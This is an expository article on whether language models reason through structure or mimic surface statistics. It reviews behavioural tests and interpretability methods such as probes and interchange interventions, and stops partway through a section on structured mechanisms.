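# Can a neural model that predicts, explains and draws analogies be told apart from one that only imitates these inferences?

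## What prediction, explanation and analogy mean in a trained model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. Such models forecast outcomes, suggest causes for observations and complete analogies, and researchers disagree about how they often get these right. A model may use the relation that makes an answer correct, for instance that rain wets grass, or it may use a pattern learned from its training text, where "rain" tends to appear near "wet grass". When both methods give the same answers, as they can on familiar questions, counting correct answers doesn't show which one a model uses.

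In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) produced such a case under controlled conditions. They trained networks from scratch on a puzzle built from arbitrary symbols. With words in place of the symbols, a network reads an example, "cat dog dog", and then the start of another, "pen cup", and must supply the missing word. The example follows the pattern ABB, so the answer is "cup". If the example were "dog cat dog", which follows the pattern ABA, the answer would be "pen". Some networks learned from data in which any symbol could be A or B. Others learned from data in which half the symbols appeared only as A and half only as B, so a network could solve the puzzles by learning which symbols go with which role. All the networks were almost perfectly accurate on new puzzles of the kind they had trained on. When Li and Webb intervened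 on the networks' internal workings, they found clear signs of the abstract rule in those trained on freely mixed symbols and almost none in those trained on fixed roles.

### How a language model computes its next word

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, writes this as p(x_t | x_{t−L}, …, x_{t−1}), where x_t is the next token and L is the largest number of earlier tokens the model can take into account. To produce a text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. The program can always pick the most likely token. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that it can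 instead add some randomness, which is why the same question may get different replies.

Training starts from random weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The training program feeds in a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the actual next token, and shifts the weights slightly to raise that token's probability. The usual measure of error, or loss, is cross-entropy, which equals −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text. For many recent models they add reinforcement learning, a further stage that uses rewards to make the model more likely to write out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers.

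The loss contains no term for causes or analogies. A network that represents how rain relates to wet grass and one that has stored the usual phrases both have a low loss if they assign a high probability to the right word. Højer points out that this objective does not enforce logical consistency. But it does not rule it out either, since it constrains the network's outputs and not how the network produces them.

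Most current language models are transformers, which are networks built as a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers and adds information about the token's position. Each layer then updates these lists. In part of each layer, components called attention heads let the numbers at one position draw on the numbers at earlier positions, with more weight on some positions than on others. In the networks of Li and Webb, for example, certain heads drew on the earlier word that matched the last word of the example, which was the first word under ABA and the second under ABB. The rest of the layer, called the feed-forward part, transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into probabilities for the next token.

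A model's activations are the numbers its layers compute as it processes a prompt. Activations depend on the prompt, while weights stay fixed after training, so a researcher who wants to know how a model reached a particular answer looks mostly at activations.

### Prediction and explanation

Prediction, or forward inference, means inferring an outcome from its causes, premises or earlier states, as in "it is raining, so the grass will be wet." Explanation, or backward inference, means inferring a cause, premise or hypothesis from an observed outcome, as in "the grass is wet, so it has probably rained." Both involve the same two facts, but their correct answers depend on different quantities, which gives a way to test a model.

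Suppose that it rains on 20% of days, that the grass is wet on 90% of rainy days, and that it is wet on 10% of dry days, perhaps because of a sprinkler. The forward question, how likely wet grass is given rain, has the answer 0.9 by assumption. For the backward question, think of 1,000 days. Rain falls on 200 of them and leaves the grass wet on 180. Of the 800 dry days, 80 also have wet grass. That makes 260 days with wet grass, and it rained on 180 of them. Bayes' rule expresses the same reasoning:

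P(rain | wet) = P(wet | rain) × P(rain) / [P(wet | rain) × P(rain) + P(wet | no rain) × P(no rain)]

= (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

P(rain) is the prior, the probability of rain before anyone looks at the grass. P(wet | rain) is the likelihood, the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true. If the garden were in a desert, where it rains on 2% of days, and P(wet | rain) and P(wet | no rain) stayed the same, the backward answer, P(rain | wet), must fall to 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098) ≈ 0.16. The forward answer, P(wet | rain), must stay at 0.9, because rain wets grass just as well in a desert. A system that has only learned that wet grass goes with rain has no prior to adjust, so its backward answer will not change.

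Changing a single number provides weak evidence, because a model that crudely lowers its answer whenever rain is rare would also shift in the right direction. The test is stronger when the experimenter varies all three numbers and checks the size of each shift. Raising P(wet | no rain) from 0.1 to 0.5, with the original prior, should lower P(rain | wet) to about 0.31, even though the problem contains no new information about rain.

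A further test adds a second possible cause. Suppose the sprinkler runs independently of the weather and always wets the grass by itself. Someone who sees wet grass and then learns that the sprinkler was on should return to the prior of 0.2 for rain, because the sprinkler already accounts for the wet grass. Psychologists call this explaining away. Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) used it in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* to separate causal from associative knowledge. Learning about the sprinkler makes rain less likely in causal reasoning, whereas mere association should make rain seem more likely or leave it unchanged, because associated things raise one another's probability. They gave four language models short descriptions of two independent causes with a shared effect and asked them to rate likelihoods from 0 to 100. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more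 strongly than human participants had in an earlier experiment, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro rated one cause as more likely when the other was present. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the study is now more useful for its test than as evidence about current models.

Forward inference is harder to test in this way. All four models rated the effect as more likely when more of its causes were present, but a system of associations would do the same. Reversing the stated rule helps to tell the two apart. The materials that Dettki and colleagues took from the human experiment include some versions in which high urbanization causes high social mobility and others in which it causes low mobility. A model that relies on familiar associations will favour one of these versions, whereas a model that uses the stated rule should follow both. A counterfactual task, such as the garden in the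 desert, is a familiar task with one assumption changed so that remembered answers fail.

A wrong answer on such tests does not by itself show that a system lacks the relation. People explain away less than they should. *BASIL* (2025), a paper on flattery in language models, notes in its review of earlier work that they also neglect base rates, meaning that they give too little weight to the prior. But according to *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), participants in a 2019 experiment combined priors and likelihoods accurately when they judged whether a man or a woman who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor. People's answers also depend on the direction of the question. Tversky and Kahneman asked in 1980 whether it is more likely that a blue-eyed mother has a blue-eyed daughter or that a blue-eyed girl has a blue-eyed mother. If blue eyes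 are equally common in both generations, the two probabilities are equal, yet people tend to favour the inference from cause to effect. One proposed reason, reported in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), is that people think of other causes, such as the father's eye colour, when they reason back from the effect, but forget them when they reason forward. Presumably everyone in that study knew that eye colour passes from parent to child. Telling a biased reasoner from one with no grasp of the relation therefore requires looking at the whole pattern of answers across changed conditions.

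In the rain example the hypotheses are given, but often the reasoner has to come up with them. Philosophers use the word "abduction" both for proposing hypotheses that would explain the evidence and for choosing the best of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) traces the first sense to Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who introduced the term, and notes that most authors now use the second. The discovery of Neptune involved both. Astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Adams and Leverrier independently proposed that an unseen eighth planet was responsible, and judged this a better explanation than an error in Newton's theory.

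Unlike deduction, abduction can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, and new information can undo its conclusions. In the encyclopedia's example, two friends who had fallen out badly go jogging together, and the natural conclusion is that they have made up. If it then turns out that they are former business partners with money matters still to settle, that conclusion loses its support, although no earlier premise has changed. An experimenter can therefore test a model's explanations by adding a fact that supplies a rival explanation and seeing whether the model withdraws or weakens its first one. To test whether a model can propose hypotheses, the experimenter has to let it come up with its own and check that each one, if true, would make the evidence unsurprising. A multiple-choice question tests only whether the model can choose between given hypotheses, and even a perfect choice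 may be what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot", because the true explanation may not be among the options.

Floridi and colleagues describe a dispute among philosophers over whether inference to the best explanation is Bayes' rule in qualitative form. On one view, the best explanation is the hypothesis with the highest probability given the evidence. Igor Douven argues instead that good explanations should get more probability than Bayes' rule gives them. Whichever side is right, the Bayesian form is more practical for testing models because it gives a number against which an experimenter can check the model's answer.

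### Three meanings of "backward"

The word "backward" covers several largely unrelated abilities. One is recalling a fact in reverse. Someone who has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia can say which country has Canberra as its capital. The fact is certain in both directions, and the task involves no prior and no rival hypothesis. Language models have had trouble with this task. In the reversal curse, a model trained on "A is B" fails to answer a question that requires "B is A".

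Inferring a cause from an effect, as in the rain example, is a different task from recalling a fact in reverse. The answer is uncertain and depends on how common the cause is and what else could have produced the effect. A model might recall facts perfectly in both directions and still fail to account for how common rain is. Another might weigh causes well when a prompt describes them but fail to retrieve a fact that its training text stated only in the opposite order.

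Working backward can also mean planning from a goal. A traveller who must be in Rome by noon works out which train arrives in time, then when that train leaves, then when to set out for the station. Planning starts from an outcome somebody wants rather than one somebody has observed. The later sections examine reversed recall and inference to causes at length and leave planning aside.

### Analogy

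An analogy maps one domain onto another while preserving the relations among their elements. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) distinguishes attributes, which belong to one object ("the sun is yellow"), from relations, which hold between two or more ("the planet revolves around the sun"). A person interprets an analogy by matching objects in the familiar domain with objects in the new one, then carrying over the relations but not the attributes.

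Gentner's main example is the comparison of the atom with the solar system, in which the sun corresponds to the nucleus and a planet to an electron. "The planet revolves around the sun" becomes "the electron revolves around the nucleus". The sun's color does not carry over to the nucleus, and some relations do not carry over either. The sun is both more massive and hotter than the planet, but the analogy conveys only the difference in mass. Gentner explains this by what she calls systematicity, a preference for relations that belong to a connected system. Mass, distance, attraction and revolution form such a system because they constrain one another. If the planet were more massive than the sun, for example, the sun would have to revolve around the planet. Temperature is not part of that system, so people leave it out.

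The account separates analogy from other kinds of likeness. If another star system resembles ours in both its objects and its relations, the likeness is literal. A sunflower that looks like the sun shares attributes with it but no relevant relations, so the match is one of mere appearance. In a more recent encyclopedia article, *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) defines analogy as the case in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements are alike. An analogy also yields new conjectures. When a fact belongs to the shared system but is known only in the familiar domain, we can conjecture that it holds in the other domain too. Such conjectures can be wrong and need checking.

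Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, turn the core of this idea into an equation. Let F be a one-to-one mapping from the elements of one domain to those of another, and let r(a, b) be the relation in which a stands to b. F is an analogy if

r(F(a), F(b)) = r(a, b)

for every pair of different elements a and b. With F(planet) = electron and F(sun) = nucleus, the relation on both sides is "revolves around", and the condition holds. With the two assignments exchanged, the left side becomes the relation of the nucleus to the electron, which is not "revolves around", and the condition fails. To use it as a test, an experimenter can withhold some pairs from training and see whether a model finds the missing counterparts from their relations alone, as Minegishi and colleagues did with small transformers.

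The equation is stricter than human practice. It requires F to preserve every relation in the domain, whereas people choose which relations count, and psychologists generally treat one-to-one matching as a strong preference that can be overridden. An experimenter who wants a single correct answer therefore has to specify the relevant relation first. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) discusses a well-known type of puzzle in which "abc" changes to "abd" and the solver must change "lmn" in the same way. Most people would answer "lmo", replacing the last letter with its successor. But "lmd" also follows a consistent rule, replacing the last letter with "d", so a model that gives this answer has not obviously failed to draw an analogy. Other items are too easy to reveal much, because anyone who sees "try" become "trying" can turn the invented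 verb "zoop" into "zooping" without knowing what it means.

A good test of analogy therefore varies the elements and the relations separately. If a puzzle keeps its relations but uses new letters or unfamiliar objects, the answer should keep its structure, with the new elements substituted. If only the relations change, the answer should change to match them. A system that matches items by resemblance, or by how often they occur together, will tend to get at least one of these cases wrong.

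### Structure, surface statistics and mimics

All these tests are meant to distinguish answers that rely on structure from answers that rely on surface statistics. Structure here means internal variables that represent elements, roles or relations and on which the model's answer causally depends. If a model's activations encode the base rate of rain but its answer to a question does not depend on that rate, the model does not use structure for that question. Surface statistics are patterns in how words or symbols occur together, which a system can exploit without representing the relation that produced them. A mimic is a system that answers correctly on familiar inputs by using surface statistics rather than structure.

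A familiar input is called in-distribution, meaning that it comes from the same distribution as the training examples. Any other input is out-of-distribution. For the fixed-role networks of Li and Webb, a new puzzle with the usual roles is still in-distribution, but one in which the A words and the B words have swapped roles is out-of-distribution. A mimic does well on in-distribution inputs by definition, so the difference between it and a system with structure should appear on out-of-distribution inputs.

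Højer offers a formal measure for part of this. It compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after a change to the prompt that preserves its logic, such as new names for the people in a problem. The distance between the two sets of probabilities (half the sum of the absolute differences) should stay below some small number ε. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2 before the change, and 0.6 and 0.4 after it, the distance is 0.2, which is large for a change that should not affect the answer. A test must also check that the answer changes when the logic requires it, because a system that always gives the same answer would score perfectly on stability. In the rain example, when the prior falls from 0.2 to 0.02, the answer has to change by the right amount.

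"Mimic" describes how a system handles a particular task over a particular range of inputs. A model may use structure for letter puzzles and surface statistics for medical diagnosis, or the reverse. Its method may also change during training. Li and Webb found that some networks first solved their puzzle by token statistics and developed the abstract rule only after much longer training. People's methods also vary by task. They can map relations between two cases placed in front of them, but often rely on surface likeness to recall a case. In a 2015 experiment that Gentner describes, participants had to argue for a course of action by analogy, and scenes from popular films offered suitable parallels. 70% drew on the film when the situation resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when only the relations matched.

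### Probes and interchange interventions

In behavioural tests, researchers change the prompt and examine the answer. They can also examine the model's activations, and studies throughout the evidence use two basic tools to do this.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a variable from a model's activations. To test whether a model represents the base rate in the rain problem, a researcher could run it on several hundred prompts in varied wording, half with a prior of 0.2 and half with 0.02, and train a probe to sort the activations at one layer into the two groups. If the probe also sorts new prompts correctly, the activations at that layer carry information about the prior. Li and Webb used probes to follow the ABA and ABB puzzle through the layers, training a probe on puzzles with one pattern and testing it on puzzles with the other. The information that carried over between patterns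 was a word's role (A or B) in early layers and the correct answer in later layers. The switch came in the middle layers, which suggests that the network applies the rule there. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

An interchange intervention addresses that question. The researcher runs the model on one input, replaces some of its activations with those from another input, and checks whether the answer changes as a hypothesis predicts. In the rain problem, she would take activations from the prompt with a prior of 0.02 and insert them into the run with a prior of 0.2. If those activations carry the prior and the model uses it, the answer should drop from 0.69 towards 0.16, even though the prompt still gives 0.2.

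The word puzzle shows why the choice of inputs matters. "Cat dog dog" and "dog cat dog" follow different patterns but end in the same word. If the researcher exchanges the activations at that last word and the answer to "pen cup" changes from "cup" to "pen", the activations must have carried something about how "dog" relates to the words before it, because the word itself was the same in both cases.

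Li and Webb ran controlled pairs of this kind and then a variant based on averages. They computed the mean activation at the third word over many ABA examples, e_A, and over many ABB examples, e_B. In a new ABA puzzle, they replaced the activation z at that word with z − e_A + e_B, to swap the average signal for one role with that for the other. Networks trained on freely mixed words then gave the answer that the ABB rule requires in 98% of trials. Networks trained on fixed roles almost never did, although they were just as accurate on ordinary puzzles.

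Results on larger pretrained models are less consistent. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports a similar exchange on the ABA and ABB patterns, in which activations from a group of attention heads restored a model's ability to follow the rule. If the heads carried only the rule, activations from a prompt with different words should work as well as activations from a prompt with the same words. They did in Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, where accuracy on ABA puzzles reached 83% either way. Activations from different words had about 69% of the effect of those from the same words in Google's Gemma 2-2B, and about 52% in Alibaba's Qwen 3-4B. The paper interprets this to mean that those two models have a component tied to particular words in addition to the abstract one. If so, a single answer can draw on both structure and surface statistics, and an experimenter has to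 measure how much each contributes.

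## The view that models match surface patterns

Some researchers hold that language models match surface patterns even when their output looks like reasoning. They accept that the patterns can be intricate and that models recombine them in new ways, but deny that models apply the rules that make their answers correct. Their main argument is that a model that had learned a rule would apply it regardless of irrelevant wording, just as a person who knows how to add gets the same total whether the problem is about kiwis or coins. If a model's accuracy falls when only irrelevant wording changes, or rises when the correct answer is a common phrase, then something other than the rule must be affecting its answers.

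### The argument from how models work

Højer, like Floridi and colleagues, argues for this view mainly from the way models produce text. He notes that definitions of reasoning usually require logical and systematic thinking. He describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a rule that assigns probabilities to the next state based on the current one. When the model writes out intermediate steps, it only applies the same kernel repeatedly. In his view, any consistency a model shows comes from regularities in its training text.

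Højer suggests measuring how closely a model follows a given rule, for example that "if A then B" and "A" together imply "B". A model follows this rule to within δ if it always gives the conclusion a probability of at least 1 − δ. Training does not reduce δ to zero, and Højer concludes that researchers should call what language models do "statistical inference" rather than "reasoning".

This argument is weak because the description fits almost any program. Software that proved theorems by strict logic and printed them one token at a time would also map each text to probabilities for the next token, with all the probability on a single token. So we can't tell whether a system uses a rule from the fact that it is a Markov kernel.

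Floridi and colleagues describe models as having a "stochastic core" and an "abductive appearance". A person who sees smoke infers a real fire, whereas a model that receives the word "smoke" produces "fire" because its training text often presents fire as the cause of smoke. If a user asks why a car won't start on a cold morning, the model may suggest a weak battery, then thick engine oil, and then settle on the battery, because people who know about cars tend to answer that way. If this account is right, a model will do well when the usual explanation is correct and badly when it isn't, as with a patient who has an unusual combination of symptoms. It will also offer explanations where a careful person would ask for more information.

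Floridi and colleagues also consider the objection that models sometimes outperform people on reasoning tests. They compare such a model to a student who has seen so many worked examples that he can solve new problems in the same format but may fail when the format changes. They concede that associations learned from text are often good enough to answer causal questions. Their examples are short dialogues written for the paper, so evidence for the view has to come from experiments that change the format.

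### Common and rare versions of the same task

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, derived specific predictions from the fact that language models learn by predicting text. Suppose a model has to decode a message. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a particular output given the input is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output)

The second factor is how common the output is as a piece of text. This should not matter when the task has only one correct answer, because P(input | output) is then zero for every other output. But a trained network rarely estimates these probabilities perfectly. Suppose it gives the correct output a likelihood of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, and the wrong one is twenty times as common. Multiplying each likelihood by how common the output is gives a ratio of 0.9 to 2, so the wrong output scores higher. McCoy and colleagues claim only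 that models' behaviour should resemble the results of this calculation, not that models carry it out.

They tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple tasks with one correct answer. One example is a shift cipher, in which the writer moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet and the reader moves it back. A shift of 13 is common on internet forums, where people use it to hide spoilers, but a shift of 2 is rare. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on several such pairs of common and rare variants.

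| Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | 51% | Decode a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort words in reverse order | 32% |

Task difficulty does not easily explain the cipher results. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but almost none with a shift of 2. Sorting provides a control. McCoy and colleagues estimate that alphabetical order is about 150 times as common in internet text as reverse alphabetical order. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending order. So reversing an order is not in itself difficult for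 the model.

GPT-4 was also less accurate when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text. On the shift of 13, it was 51% accurate when the hidden message was an ordinary sentence and 13% accurate when it was an unlikely string of words. When it reversed a list of words, the same change lowered its accuracy from 97% to 53%. Its mistakes were often fluent. Given a message with a shift of 12 that decoded to "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

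This is good evidence that the frequency of text affected GPT-4's answers on tasks where frequency is irrelevant, but weaker evidence that GPT-4 lacked the rules. McCoy and colleagues say they are claiming that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that models cannot do them. In most of the experiments they asked only for the answer, although they knew that asking a model to work step by step can raise its accuracy substantially.

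OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early model trained by reinforcement learning to write out long intermediate steps. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran some of the same tests on its preview version. Most of the gap between common and rare tasks disappeared. On acronyms, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. But the gap returned on harder problems. When every word in a list began with "i", so that o1 had to sort by later letters, it did substantially better in alphabetical than in reverse order. Accuracy also still depended heavily on the probability of the answer, ranging on ciphers from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

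McCoy and colleagues also counted the tokens that o1 produced before answering. It used far more for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, although its accuracy on the two was almost the same. They took this as a sign that rare tasks were still harder for it. The extra tokens are not evidence for the pattern-matching view by themselves, since a person who understood both tasks would probably also take longer over the unfamiliar one. The effect of likely answers is harder to explain if the model is only applying a rule. McCoy and colleagues suggest that this effect may arise as the model writes its steps, or as it chooses between lines of reasoning and favours those that lead to a plausible sentence.

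### Familiar tasks with a changed assumption

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built eleven counterfactual tasks, including addition in unusual number bases, a version of Python that counts list positions from 1, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. In base 9, for example, a carry is worth nine, so 25 + 36 is 62, because 5 + 6 makes one nine with two left over. A model that has only memorized base-10 sums would answer 61. Other researchers have done the same with letter-string analogies by reordering the alphabet.

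GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Google's PaLM 2 mostly did better than chance on the altered tasks, but consistently worse than on the originals. In arithmetic, some models' accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Accuracy was again higher on the more familiar variants. All the models added better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. Among the altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 did best with drop D, which is popular with guitarists.

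A model told to work in base 9 might fail because it kept working in base 10. To check, Wu and colleagues asked easier questions that depend on the same instruction, such as which number follows a given one. In base 9, the number after 18 is 20. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still lost accuracy on the main task. Including up to 16 worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap with base 10 on addition problems, but the gap remained substantial in bases 9, 11 and 16.

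Wu and colleagues describe reasoning and reciting as the ends of a continuum, and they do not conclude that the models were only reciting. Models that did better on an original task also tended to do better on its altered version, which suggests that some of the ability carried over.

### Competence and performance

The main reply to all these studies is that a model can fail a task for reasons other than lacking the ability. Linguists distinguish competence, what someone knows or is able to do, from performance, what they actually do on a given occasion. Someone who understands multiplication may still get 47 × 86 wrong in their head because they lose track of a carry. Wu and colleagues apply this distinction to people. They expect that people would also do worse at unfamiliar tasks in limited time, but would recover with time to think and revise.

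The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between performance and competence to machines in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). He argued that a difference between people and machines on a test may reflect the limits each works under, and that a fair comparison needs to put them under similar limits. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested a version of this idea in *Auxiliary Task Demands Mask the Capabilities of Smaller Language Models* (2024). An auxiliary demand is anything a test requires beyond the ability it is meant to measure. To test whether a model distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, a researcher can ask it which of two sentences is better or compare the probabilities it assigns to them. The first method also requires the model to understand a question about grammar. Hu and Frank found that models generally did better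 with the less demanding method, and that the difference was larger for smaller models.

This reply has some force against the altered tasks of Wu and colleagues, who acknowledge that equal difficulty is not always possible. Base 11 requires an extra digit. A musician asked for a note of "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one. The reply is weaker against the cipher results. Every shift requires the same operations, and when McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell a thousand words, it got 99.9% right, so trouble with letters cannot account for the failures. GPT-4's success with shifts of 1 and 3 also counts against the explanation that it had a general method for shift ciphers but could not carry it out without writing down its steps, since the same limit applied to those shifts.

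### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested models on new versions of problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics word problems that need only the four basic operations. They took 100 of the problems, replaced the names and numbers with variables, and generated 50 versions of each. This produced 50 tests of 100 questions, all requiring the same steps as the originals. They tested 25 models, mostly small open ones but also GPT-4o and o1-preview.

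Models did worse when the numbers in a problem changed than when only the names did. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than the middle of their range of scores on the new versions. One explanation, which the researchers raise, is that some of the original problems had leaked into the training data. The drop in accuracy varied widely and was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B.

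Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasise how much each model's score varied between tests. The gap between the best and worst scores was more than 12 percentage points for Google's Gemma 2 9B and around 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. They consider this too much for a pupil who understands the mathematics. But if a solver gets each question right with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, its score on a test of 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. Over 50 tests, its best and worst scores would typically differ by about 18 points. The observed spread therefore adds little evidence beyond the fact that the models made mistakes.

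A second experiment, in which the researchers added a statement that sounds relevant but changes nothing, provides better evidence. In their example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model tested, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini and significantly for o1-preview. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra statement mostly did not help.

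We would expect a system that has learned to turn each statement in a word problem into an operation to subtract the small kiwis. A pupil might make the same mistake after years of problems in which every number mattered. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not give the questions to people, so we cannot tell from their results how unusual the mistake is, though people do make errors of this general kind, as a later section describes. Small kiwis still count as kiwis, so a model that used the meaning of the problem should not have subtracted them.

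The results so far come from models from 2023 and 2024, all of which have been replaced by newer ones. No one seems to have published a systematic re-run of these tests on models from 2025 and 2026. The results are best read as a record of how the earlier models performed, and as a source of methods.

### Which training documents affect an answer

A model that does well on familiar problems and worse on altered ones may be retrieving stored answers, or it may have learned a procedure that works best on familiar material. Laura Ruis and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's answer would change if a given document had counted for slightly more or less in training. For two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, they ranked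 about five million training documents by their influence on answers to factual questions and simple math problems.

For factual questions, such as the height of a mountain, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For mathematical questions that shared a method, documents that influenced one answer tended to influence the others. For example, the slope of the line through (2, 3) and (4, 11) is (11 − 3) / (4 − 2) = 4, and a question about two other points uses the same method with different numbers. The influential documents rarely contained the answer itself, but many showed how to do the calculation, in a formula or in computer code.

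This counts against the simplest pattern-matching view, in which a model looks up an answer it has seen. It does not show that the models learned the procedure in a general form. A network that had learned how slope calculations are usually written, and filled in new numbers, would depend on the same documents. The cipher results show how narrow a learned procedure can be, since GPT-4's success with shifts of 1 and 3 hardly extended to a shift of 2. Influence functions also only estimate each document's effect, because nobody retrains the model without it, and the five million documents were a small sample of the training data.

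### Riddles without a trick

The most recent evidence for the view comes from *The Riddle Riddle*, in which Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested 100 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no trick to explain.

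| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% |

About nine in ten of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. To test whether memorization contributed, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. People who hold the pattern-matching view would predict this, and they see a similar failure in the reversal curse.

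Questions that sound like riddles nearly always have a trick, so one could argue that the models behaved sensibly. Fascendini and colleagues answer that the models still failed to check whether the content called for a trick. This seems right for the cowboy, because leaving on Monday after one night needs no special explanation, even if the wording strongly suggests a trick.

The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are harder to explain on this view. It had memorized as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved three times as many of the altered ones. A model that has memorized a riddle evidently can avoid repeating the memorized answer, and an average over models that differ this much cannot support a general claim about language models.

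The experiment also ran no model in a thinking mode, in which it writes out intermediate steps before answering, and the prompt asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Such steps helped o1 close most of the gap between common and rare tasks, so the riddle results may not hold for the same models with thinking switched on. The comparison with people is also uneven. Each person saw three genuine and three altered riddles in mixed order and could notice that some questions were straightforward, while the models received each riddle separately. The researchers also excluded people's answers to riddles they already knew but did not do this for the models, which affects the scores on genuine riddles more than those on altered ones.

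### What a fair altered task holds constant

An altered task can show that a model relies on familiar material only if familiarity is all that changed. The original and altered versions should require the same steps and be equally hard for a solver that knows the rule. If this is in doubt, the experimenter can test people on both versions, with the same instructions and context as the model. The correct answers should also be equally likely as text. McCoy and colleagues ensured this in their acronym task by using the same target words in both versions, so that a model had to produce "PARTIES" from first letters in one version and from second letters in the other.

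The model also needs the same room for intermediate steps in both versions, and a separate check should confirm that it understood the change. Finally, the altered question needs a clear answer. One altered riddle is about something that belongs to you but that nobody else uses. The researchers suggested a toothbrush, but many other answers fit, so they had to accept a range of them when scoring it.

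Even under these conditions, the remaining accuracy needs explaining as well as the loss. GPT-4 sorted 80% of its lists into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order. But one of those lists had 13 words, which can be arranged in more than six billion ways, so guessing would almost never produce the right order. Part of what GPT-4 had learned about sorting therefore carried over to the rare version.

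## The view that models have learned structured mechanisms

Other researchers hold that language models make at least some inferences by using structure, and they look for that structure inside the models. They argue that a network with a limited number of weights cannot store every sequence that follows a pattern such as ABA, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives about 100 million ordered pairs of A and B. During training, a change to the weights that captures the pattern lowers the loss on all these sequences at once.

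This shows only that training on prediction could produce internal variables and operations on them. The evidence that it has comes from experiments in which researchers found such a variable and changed it, and the model then gave the answer that the rule gives for the new value. There would be no reason to expect that result if the model had only associated the words of a question with the words of its answer.

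### From tokens to roles and back

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for variables of this kind in pretrained models, using the ABA and ABB patterns that Li and Webb later used to train small networks. Psychologists had used similar patterns in 1999 to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants, because when the items are arbitrary, a solver cannot rely on which ones usually occur together.

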